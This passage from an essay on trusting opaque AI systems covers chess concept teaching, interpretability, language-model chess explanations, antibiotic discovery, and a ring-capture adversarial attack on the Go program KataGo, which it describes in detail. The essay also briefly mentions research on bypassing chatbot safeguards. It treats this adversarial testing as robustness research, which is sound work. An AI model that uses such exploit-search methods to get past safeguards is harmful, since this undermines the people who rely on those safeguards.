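Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. In another prototype of the same concept, White plays a quiet queen move to d2 and later offers a pawn beside its own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. They suggest that both exploit the opponent's weaknesses while improving the placement of White's pieces, but warn that this description may not capture the whole idea. So the method can find a concept and supply examples of it even when no one can say exactly what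 the concept is.

### The grandmasters' scores

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts, which the researchers had randomly assigned to the later test.

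| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four players improved, and together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Nearly half of the extra solutions came from the player who had started at zero. Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

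Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would be overwhelming evidence of improvement. That standard error is hard to reconcile with their counts. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.32. The gain is still more than chance would usually produce, but not by much, and the data for all 13 concepts came from only four people. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

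The lack of a reported control group is a bigger problem. Players might have improved simply because they had warmed up or learned what sort of answer to expect. The published solutions are mostly quiet moves that a strong player would not consider first. In one puzzle, most players would capture a pawn and continue attacking the king, while AlphaZero withdraws its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. After a dozen such solutions, a grandmaster may start looking for strange quiet moves in every puzzle.

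Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They argue that players at this level routinely search for non-obvious ideas, so such a hint should help them less than it would help others. That may be so, but a control would have been better. Some of the student networks trained on random positions as a control. A second group of grandmasters could likewise have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions before taking the same final test.

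The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. According to the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, they marked a right move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong. This guards against lucky guesses but makes the scores depend on somebody's judgement. The study doesn't show whether the players went on to win more games.

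The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, much as Go players had when they studied AlphaGo's games. They weren't shown concept vectors, names for the concepts or any account of what the network computed. Looking inside AlphaZero affected only which positions they saw. The student networks learned more from prototypes than from random positions, which is some evidence that this selection helped. Nobody has made the same comparison with people. A good chess coach might have taught the grandmasters just as much by picking striking moments from AlphaZero's games.

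The players also could not check how AlphaZero would respond to a different reply, as Go professionals could with open engines. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this ability so that players could find out why the program did not choose their move.

### Practice against machines that explained nothing

Chess players were learning from computers long before anyone could look inside one. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studied the chess computers that went on sale in the late 1970s, which gave no reasons for their moves. The machines became popular in the West, but a microchip shortage kept them out of the Soviet Union, according to INSEAD Knowledge's account of the research. The researchers could therefore compare players in a period when only the West had the machines with players in a later period when both sides had them.

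Their data covered over 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games. Access to the computers improved people's results, apparently because good human opponents were scarce and a machine was always available. This is much better evidence of learning than the grandmaster study offers, because it comes from thousands of players and measures success in real games against other people. However, East and West differed in other ways that such a comparison may not fully account for.

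Computers were an imperfect substitute for human opponents, who make characteristic mistakes. Players who trained against computers saw fewer of these mistakes and so did not learn to exploit them. Explaining the computers' moves would not have helped much, because the players lacked knowledge about how people play.

These players mostly wanted practice at things that people already understood. The grandmasters in Schut's study were already among the best in the world and were trying to learn something that no opponent or coach could show them. Explanation, or at least a careful choice of examples, is more likely to be needed in their case. But the two studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much it adds.

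### Tracing a single decision

A more ambitious approach is to trace how the network computes a move from a position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela's network plays at grandmaster level even without search.

Single neurons in such a network tend to respond to many unrelated things. Lin and colleagues trained two types of replacement parts that approximate each layer as a sum of many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Three chess players rated features and neurons from 1 to 5 on how consistently each responded to one kind of thing. Features averaged 4.15 for one type of replacement part and 3.73 for the other, while ordinary neurons averaged 2.05. Some features have simple meanings, such as the squares a knight can reach.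 In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) also found features for tactics such as forks and pins in a related network, and could link them to the squares involved.

Lin and colleagues then removed features one at a time and measured the effect on each move's probability and on later features. This test works like deleting the words that an explanation marks as important. The explanation fails if the removal makes no difference.

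In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture. The trace showed that the network had represented relevant facts about the attack. Some features carried information about the bishop supporting the queen, which the mate requires, and others tracked the squares a black rook defended. Lin and colleagues attribute the error to the network giving too much weight to features concerned with defence around the pawn on g2.

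This explanation teaches a chess player nothing about chess, since any club player would find the mate. It is more useful to someone who wants to improve or check the network, because a record of wins and losses could show that the network sometimes misses a mate but not why. The flaw may hardly matter in ordinary play, since a search one move deep finds the mate anyway. The explanation is also based on replacement parts that only approximate the network, and on a few positions that the researchers chose to study closely.

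### Explanations in words

Most chess players would rather read a sentence about a weak king than a diagram of features. Language models can write such sentences easily, but have often been poor at chess. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) therefore gave a language model an engine's evaluations and a list of the concepts that mattered in the position. Without this help, GPT-4o wrote that a queen move was good because it avoided exchanges, whereas the human commentator had liked the move because an exchange of rooks would help the attack.

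Later systems learned to choose the move as well. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model the solution to each puzzle from the chess engine Stockfish and told it to write out its reasoning as if it were discovering the answer. They trained a small model, C1, on these texts, then trained it on further puzzles with a reward that depended only on the final move. C1 solved 48.1% of the test puzzles, while the teacher solved 40.8% without the answers.

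Nothing in this procedure makes the explanations faithful, though Tang and colleagues describe them that way. Stockfish found its moves by searching huge numbers of positions. The teacher's text is an invented account of how a person might have found them, and the later training rewards C1 for a correct move regardless of the text before it.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a language model directly to Leela's network so that it could use the network's activations as it wrote. Their model, QUEEN, explains a position by discussing candidate moves, then chooses one. To improve QUEEN, they had it explain the positions that arise after its three most promising moves, merged those explanations into a better one for the original position, and trained it on the result. After seven rounds, QUEEN had an estimated Lichess rating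 of 2697, close to the median of 2730 for grandmasters on that chess site. C1 lost all 32 of its games in the same test.

QUEEN's explanations were weaker than its moves. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, graded explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they used chess ideas correctly and without inventing things. QUEEN scored 2.76 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 3.61, though a model's grades for its own work are probably biased. Bhaskar and colleagues think that when QUEEN describes a tactic that isn't on the board, the error can remain after the merging step and enter the next round of training.

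They also considered whether QUEEN might copy Leela's move and then make up an explanation for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose differently from Leela 53.8% of the time. This makes copying unlikely, but QUEEN's explanation could still have little to do with its choice. Testing that would require changing the explanation and seeing whether the move changes too.

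A player who wants to learn may not mind if an explanation misdescribes the model's computation, since it can still contain something true about the position, and an engine can check any recommended line. But the explanation does need some chess content, and Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, found surprisingly little in those of one small model, GPT-4.1-mini. She removed every explicit mention of a move from the explanations and had other models guess the move from the board and the remaining text. If an explanation gives real reasons for a move, they should make the move easier to guess.

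With the board alone, a Llama model guessed GPT-4.1-mini's move 4.7% of the time. Adding the explanation with the moves masked raised this only to 7.3%, a difference that could be chance, while adding the full text raised it to 68%. The test is hard to pass because a good chess explanation has to mention squares and moves, and because the guessing models were weak players. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 38–40% of its own moves from the masked text, but it may partly have been choosing the same move again from the board.

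The text did affect other models' choices. When Parfenova gave a model a short explanation from a different puzzle, the correct move was among its top three in 26% of cases, compared with 42% when it saw only the board. Familiar chess vocabulary did not indicate a good move either. In rook endings, GPT-4.1-mini's move was easier to guess when its explanation mentioned an idea typical of such endings, but that move was correct only 9% of the time, compared with 14% when the explanation mentioned none.

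## Superhuman Go programs that lost to a simple strategy

Go players study with KataGo because its results are so good. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that with 512 simulations per move its Elo rating would be about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human. But they trained a program that beat KataGo in 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move. The program lost to one of the researchers, a Go novice. On a public server, it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games.

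The program that beat the superhuman Go program lost to beginners. It was an *adversary*, trained to exploit one opponent rather than to play well in general. These results are more like rock-paper-scissors than an Elo ranking, in which a program that beats the champion should also beat beginners.

### Searching for a failure

The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, whereas KataGo had trained against itself. When the adversary looked ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. Wang and colleagues only had to give positions to KataGo's network and see what it returned, without needing to read its weights.

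An untrained adversary would have lost every game against the full version of KataGo and learned little. The researchers therefore started it against early, weak versions, moved on to stronger ones as it began to win, and then gradually increased how much search KataGo used. This training took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited KataGo's tendency to pass too early when playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo would pass in positions where the scoring rules gave the adversary the win. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the patched program and got the adversary that wins 97% of the time.

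Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without finding a way to exploit this weakness. Its creator, David Wu, had fixed some earlier weaknesses by hand. For example, he added code that reads ladders, which are long zigzag chases across the board. But a programmer can only fix a weakness by hand if somebody has noticed it.

### How the attack works

Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to them are the group's liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the adversary has White and KataGo has Black:

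- By move 9, White has already played several poor moves, and KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%.
- At move 20, White starts to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones are dead, meaning that they can't avoid capture. Elsewhere White stays near the edges and lets Black take the centre.
- Black surrounds the dead stones, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. From move 74, White slowly builds a second wall around the outside of the ring.
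- For more than 100 moves, Black could save the ring easily. Someone who had played for a few months might find the right move.
- White's move 189 makes the capture unavoidable. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black can't recover.

In games like this, KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

More search reduces KataGo's losses to this strategy but does not prevent them. With 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour even on a fast home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The researchers also tested it on five positions from lost games where one good move would still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all five, even with a billion simulations.

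Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the attack from records of the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program then available on the server. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* quotes him as saying the method is "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

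Like the professionals who studied AlphaGo's games, Pelrine could learn only from moves. His task was probably easier because the strategy doesn't depend on an exact position. He had to place stones for KataGo to surround, surround KataGo's stones in turn, and keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He beat Leela Zero with the same strategy, and other people have since used it to beat several more programs.

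### An average over the opponents met

A win rate is an average over the opponents that a program happened to meet. If a share $p_i$ of its games is against opponent $i$, and it wins a fraction $w_i$ of those games, then

$$\text{average} = \sum_i p_i w_i \qquad\qquad \text{worst case} = \min_i w_i$$

A very low $w_i$ hardly affects the average if $p_i$ is small enough. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents but only 3% against people who use the ring attack, and that one opponent in 10,000 uses it. Its overall win rate is then

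$$0.9999 \times 99.9\% + 0.0001 \times 3\% \approx 99.89\%$$

Without any attackers, the program's win rate would be 99.90%. Over 10,000 games, attackers add about one loss to the ten or so it would have anyway. A test of 1,000 games against randomly chosen opponents would have about a 90% chance of including no attackers.

KataGo's win rate drops to about 51% if half its opponents learn the attack, and to 3% against someone who always uses it, even though the program is the same in each case. The attacker deliberately causes a distribution shift by steering the game into positions that rarely come up in normal play or when KataGo plays itself.

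### Looking for the cause inside the network

Wang and colleagues then looked inside KataGo for the source of the error. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The best move and the safety of every group were the same in both. In layer 26 of the network, a few channels (sets of neurons with one neuron for each point on the board) responded very differently to the two positions. When KataGo's developers later trained it on positions with rings, the same channels changed in a similar way.

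This links the channels to the error but doesn't explain the error. Wang and colleagues warn that layer 26 may not be the root cause, because the retrained network already differs noticeably from the old one in earlier layers.

Wu has suggested that KataGo may have counted the same liberties more than once when a group formed a ring. Its network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points, and a count of liberties could pass from stone to stone along a group. In a ring, the count would come back to where it started, and the network could then treat a ring with three liberties as if it had six or nine.

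In a comment on the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, Wu estimates that such a shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a better rule. He is more than 70% confident that this is roughly what happens. The comparison of activations is compatible with his idea but doesn't show that the network counts anything twice.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether convolution caused the weakness. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. The program played at roughly the level of top professionals, but a ring attack still beat it, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, which fits the other half of Wu's explanation, that the network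 saw too few rings in training.

The researchers could only begin this work after the adversary had found the flaw, because without examples of rings they would not have known which positions to compare.

### New attacks on the repaired programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings as the starting point for a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%. By May 2023, a new KataGo network using search won all 400 test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, after which the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

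Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo, which had had more of this training, and tried two other defences. One was the vision transformer. The other alternated between training an attacker and training a defender, for nine rounds. They trained new adversaries against each defence:

| Defended program | New attack | Simulations per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
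| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separate attacker's win rate against the nine-round defender fell from 81% to 4% when the defender used 4,096 simulations. But training the attacker that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo took only 9% as much computing as training KataGo.

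In the "gift" attack, which involves no ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This attack also works less well when KataGo searches more deeply.

The ring attacks differ mainly in the size and shape of the stones inside the ring. A person who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all, but the networks had to learn the variants more or less separately. Tseng and colleagues call a program *human-robust* if it never makes a game-losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill would reliably avoid, and none of the defended programs met this standard.

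*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 published games by the original adversary, it reduced what the paper calls the attack probability from 70% to 24%. This is a real improvement, but the test used recorded games from a known attack, so it doesn't show how the network would do against a new one. KataGo's 400 straight wins against the original adversary had the same limitation.

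### Whether anyone needed to understand the network

KataGo's losses don't prove that people must understand a program before they rely on it, because the evidence against KataGo also came from its performance. The researchers built an opponent, played games and counted the wins. This search revealed a flaw that nobody had found by reading the network, and it didn't require a theory of how the network worked. Such searches may also come to take less work. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for varied situations in which a game-playing program fails, without training an adversary first.

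A failed search for an exploit is much weaker evidence about a program's safety than a successful one. The original adversary made little progress for the equivalent of several hundred days on one graphics processor, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even when KataGo searched deeply. Researchers who had stopped earlier might have concluded that KataGo was safe. During the nine rounds of attack and defence, three of the defenders held up fairly well against the attackers trained to beat them, but the ninth attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck.

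A correct account of how the network judges groups might show whether any version of the attack would still work against a repaired program, but the work on KataGo's activations has not produced one. For now, the best evidence comes from new attempts to beat the program.

The flaw hardly matters to someone who only wants to review ordinary games. Rings of this kind are rare in normal play, so KataGo's advice is nearly always as good as its record suggests, and the flaw probably does little harm to the studies that used KataGo to rate professionals' moves. KataGo also continues to improve at game review. In 2026 its developers released stronger transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that its game-review service now misreads complicated fights less often.

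Offering a large prize to anyone who could beat KataGo would be different, because it would attract people who search for flaws. Companies that release chatbots are in a similar position, since some users will try to get around the safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study that found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use, although developers have made such attacks much more work to carry out.

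## New antibiotics: predictions that a laboratory can test

Researchers had to train an adversary against KataGo to discover that it misjudged rings of stones. Chemists can test a neural network's prediction about a molecule more easily, by adding the molecule to a dish of bacteria and seeing whether the bacteria grow. This is an independent check, a way to test a single output without knowing how the system produced it. A doctor usually can't test a prediction about a patient this way before acting on it. Early in the search for antibiotics, a wrong prediction wastes little more than a sample and some laboratory time.

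### Halicin

In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested a collection of 2,335 different molecules, all approved drugs or natural products, on the bacterium *E. coli*. About 5% of them cut growth by at least 80%. The researchers then trained a network to predict the probability of this effect from a molecule's structure. The network passes information along the bonds between atoms, so after several rounds the numbers for each bond reflect a larger part of the molecule. It combines these numbers into a single vector, which it uses to make the prediction.

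On test data, the network had an AUROC of 0.896, where AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing would score 0.5. The researchers next used the network to rank molecules from the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of 6,111 compounds investigated for various diseases. They later retrained it on the new results and used it to rank molecules from two more libraries.

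| Molecules tested in the laboratory | Active |
|---|---|
| Repurposing Hub, 99 highest scores | 51 (52%) |
| Repurposing Hub, 63 lowest scores | 2 (3%) |
| Anti-tuberculosis library, 200 highest and 100 lowest scores | 0 |
| ZINC15 database, 23 selected molecules | 8 (35%) |

The first two rows are good evidence that the network's ranking was informative. The failure in the third row is also fairly reassuring, because the network was not confidently wrong about unfamiliar chemistry. The anti-tuberculosis library contained molecules very different from the training set, and none scored above about 0.37, compared with 0.97 for the best molecule in the Hub. The network scored more than 107 million molecules from ZINC15 in four days, and the researchers chose high scorers that did not resemble known antibiotics. A molecule counted as active here if it inhibited any of five species.

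Halicin came from the Hub. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics* connects it with a screen of more than 100 million molecules, but that screen came later. The network ranked halicin only 89th. Stokes and colleagues picked it from the 51 active molecules because it was unlike the training molecules, had low predicted toxicity, and had already reached preclinical research as a possible diabetes treatment. Four of the five other models they tried ranked it between 273rd and 1,987th, so a team testing the top 99 from any of those four would have missed it.

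The network's score came without an explanation, but the researchers could test halicin without one. Halicin killed *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and inhibited many drug-resistant strains of other species, though not *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The researchers also infected wounds on mice with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists the antibiotics normally used against it. After a day of treatment, five of six mice had no detectable bacteria in the wound, while untreated wounds had about 100 million per gram. In a second experiment, halicin cleared *Clostridioides difficile* from all four treated mice within 96 hours, while the standard drug, metronidazole, did no better than a dummy treatment. The groups of mice were small, and halicin remains a candidate until trials show that it is safe and effective in people.

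Stokes and colleagues studied the bacteria to find out how halicin kills them. They first tried to breed resistant *E. coli*, since the mutations might have shown what halicin attacks, but no resistant mutants appeared in 30 days. They then measured which genes the bacteria turned up or down, and the changes suggested that halicin was disrupting the electrochemical gradient across the cell membrane, which bacteria need to survive. Halicin also became weaker as the surroundings became less acidic, as expected if it disrupts this gradient. A fluorescent dye that responds to the membrane's voltage gave further support. The team concluded that halicin breaks down the difference in acidity between the two sides of the membrane.

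An explanation of the network's score might still have been interesting. Halicin was very unlike any known antibiotic by the measure Stokes and colleagues used, but *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that it has a nitro group on a five-membered ring, as do the antibiotics nitrofurantoin and metronidazole. The network may have given halicin a high score partly because of that group. But the mutations that protect *E. coli* from nitrofurantoin did not protect it from halicin, so a chemist who inferred from the shared group that the drugs work alike could have been misled.

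### Finding the part of a molecule that earns the score

Felix Wong led a second search, working with James Collins, one of the senior researchers on the halicin study, and the team used an explanation to decide what to test. *'Explainable' AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023), a summary published in *Nature*, describes how they searched more than 12 million compounds for the chemical substructures behind a neural network's predictions. They first tested 39,312 compounds for activity against *Staphylococcus aureus* and for toxicity to human cells. They then trained networks to predict both and kept compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity.

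For these compounds, the researchers looked for a *rationale*, a small piece of the molecule that would still get a high score from the network on its own. A molecule has too many possible pieces to try them all, so the method uses a kind of tree search, as *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* notes. Each move removes an outer bond or ring, and the network scores what is left. The formula for choosing moves is much like AlphaGo's, but it uses the network's score for the smaller piece where AlphaGo uses the probability that a human would play the move.

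Consider an invented molecule with four parts in a row, A–B–C–D. Suppose a piece has to score at least 0.80, and the network gives these scores:

| Piece | Score |
|---|---|
| A–B–C–D | 0.90 |
| A–B–C | 0.86 |
| B–C–D | 0.82 |
| A–B | 0.35 |
| B–C | 0.60 |
| C–D | 0.85 |
| Any single part | below 0.30 |

1. The search can remove only an end, so its first choice is between D and A.
2. Removing D looks better, because A–B–C scores 0.86. But from there, removing either end takes the score below 0.80.
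3. The search goes back and removes A, which leaves B–C–D at 0.82.
4. It then removes B. The remaining piece, C–D, scores 0.85.
5. Neither C nor D scores well alone, so C–D is the smallest piece that passes, and the search returns it as the rationale.

A method that always made the best-looking cut would have stopped at A–B–C. If many high-scoring molecules have C–D as their rationale, chemists can treat those molecules as a possible structural class and test several of them.

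The rationale is faithful in a limited sense, since the network does give C–D a high score. The test is roughly the opposite of deleting the words that an explanation marks as important, because it deletes everything else. But it shows only that C–D is enough for a high score. In the example, A–B–C also scores 0.86 without D, so a high score doesn't require all of C–D. A fragment's score could also be unreliable, because fragments may be unlike the whole molecules in the training data. Even a perfect rationale would not explain how the molecule kills bacteria.

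Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds and found that the active ones were concentrated in the classes the rationales had identified. This suggests that the rationales helped them choose, though compounds with a rationale may simply have received higher scores from the network. Comparing compounds with equal scores, some with a rationale and some without, would help separate these two possibilities. One class worked against two dangerous groups of drug-resistant bacteria, MRSA (methicillin-resistant *S. aureus*) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci. It also reduced the number of bacteria in mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh.

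### A candidate or a pattern

The halicin study produced a drug candidate and eight other active molecules from ZINC15 that had no stated pattern in common. If halicin fails in people, the network's score doesn't make it obvious what to try next. Wong's study also produced candidates, but it identified which part of the molecule to keep as well. Chemists can change the rest, perhaps to reduce side effects, and have a reason to expect that some of the variants will still work.

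The difference is smaller than it may sound, because chemists can also find what active molecules share by comparing them, as they did for decades before neural networks. A rationale saves some of that work and lets them start before testing many members of the class.

*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* calls the explainable search a significant advance over halicin's discovery, on the grounds that the discovery lacked a mechanistic explanation. This seems to confuse an explanation of how a drug works with a rationale, which explains the network's prediction. Stokes and colleagues did find a mechanism for halicin in the laboratory. The laboratory and animal results matter much more than the rationale for deciding whether to rely on either drug.

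### Sullivan's argument about opaque models

Scientists often want a model to help them understand the world as well as make predictions. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that they don't have to understand the model first. In her view, a model's opacity limits understanding less than *link uncertainty* does, which is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

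One of her examples is a climate model that has to compute factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A program can do this in at least two ways, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one it uses as long as the answers are right.

Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of coin occupy a board, and a coin moves to the closest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. After enough moves the board is segregated, although the rule doesn't require any coin to have a majority of its own type around it. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences. Showing that it does arise this way requires evidence that people really move for such reasons, and studying the moves of individual coins more closely could not provide it. Sullivan notes that researchers tested this explanation only many years later and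 found limited support for it.

She thinks neural networks are similar. Researchers know how they trained and tested a network, and they have rough methods for finding which inputs most affect its output. In her view, this is usually enough to start learning about the phenomenon, provided further evidence supports the link.

The comparison with factorials is weak, though. People who ignore how a program computes a factorial still know exactly what it computes, but nobody can say what function the antibiotic network computes except by referring to its outputs. Schelling could also reason about the consequences of the rule his coins follow because he chose it, whereas the network's rules came from training. A scientist may learn from accurate predictions that certain molecules kill bacteria without understanding why.

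Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, makes a different objection. She argues that machine learning models in science are already grounded in data, unlike Schelling's board, and that Sullivan overstates how much they explain. The models show that some things in the world carry information about others, but not what causes connect them. Jensen calls this lack of causal knowledge *mechanism uncertainty*.

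Halicin fits Jensen's description fairly well. The first laboratory tests gave decent evidence linking the network's scores to bacterial growth, but the researchers still didn't know how halicin killed bacteria. Sullivan is right that they could make progress without examining the network's internals, since they learned the mechanism by studying the bacteria.

Sullivan's view also leaves some room for interpretability. In a later paper, Sullivan writes that what matters is the higher-level features a model relies on, not the inner details of how it works. Researchers may need something like a rationale to identify those features. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022) adds that when a mistaken conclusion would do more harm, scientists need both stronger outside validation and more transparency about the model. An early antibiotic search should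 require only modest transparency, because the next step is another test.

### A clue from a model of DNA in the blood

Sometimes a model predicts well, but nobody knows which biological signal to investigate. The neuroscience company Prima Mente had this problem with Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control genes. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, says Prima Mente needed to narrow down the many signals the model might be using before it could validate particular ones and move towards regulatory approval.

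Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the two companies first trained simple models to read properties of a DNA fragment from Pleiades' activations. These models easily recovered the fragment's length and methylation, which shows that the activations contained this information but not that the classifier used it. The companies then broke the activations down into features, much as researchers have done with chess networks, and estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

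This surprised the researchers. Earlier studies had connected Alzheimer's with methylation, and others had used fragment length to detect cancer, but nobody had systematically tried length for Alzheimer's. To test the idea without Pleiades, they calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome. They kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that stood out most consistently in the training data and used them to fit a simple statistical model that people can read.

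The training data came from 81 people, about half of them with a diagnosis of Alzheimer's. On 25 people from a separate study, the simple models gave these results:

| Signals used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some information about who has the disease, since its interval lies above 0.5. The evidence that length works better than methylation is much weaker, because their intervals overlap a great deal. The length measures might also reflect how the studies collected and processed blood rather than anything about Alzheimer's. The test on a separate group makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, and Goodfire acknowledges the problem. A version of the model failed to detect Parkinson's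 disease, scoring 0.51. That may mean the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, or that the model doesn't work well on data from another study.

Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. "Finding" seems a bit strong, since the result still needs laboratory work on the biology and larger studies, which the companies say are under way. But it is a good example of a testable hypothesis. A researcher who knew the cancer work could have tried fragment length anyway, though the analysis gave a reason to try it before thousands of other things.

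Other attempts to learn biology from a model's insides have gone less well. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reports promising results for models of proteins but disappointing ones for models of single cells, and attributes the underlying difficulty to interpretability explaining the model rather than the world. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined two single-cell models, Geneformer and scGPT, and catalogued more than 107,000 features. Many matched known biology, such as groups of genes that work together, but the models contained very little about which genes control which. Even with data from several tissues, his test for such control succeeded for only 5 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that turn genes up or down.

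*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) also compared the models' internal connections with experiments in which biologists had turned down individual genes. The connections predicted the direction of the effect correctly 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The models had mostly learned which genes tend to be active together. A biologist who treated the connections as causal would have been wrong, even if the paper described the models accurately.

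## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof that was certain before it was understood

A computer program can check every step of a mathematical proof. If all the steps are valid, the theorem is true in every case, however anyone found the proof. This independent check is stronger than a laboratory test, which can show that a molecule kills bacteria in one dish but not that it will do so in the next. In November 2026 mathematicians used proof-checking programs to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. At that point nobody could explain the proof, including the mathematician who released it.

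### The problem and the proof

The hypothesis is about prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. A standard formula, $\mathrm{li}(x) = \int_0^x dt/\ln t$, estimates how many there are up to $x$. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the error of this estimate:

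$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, and $C$ is a constant. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high.

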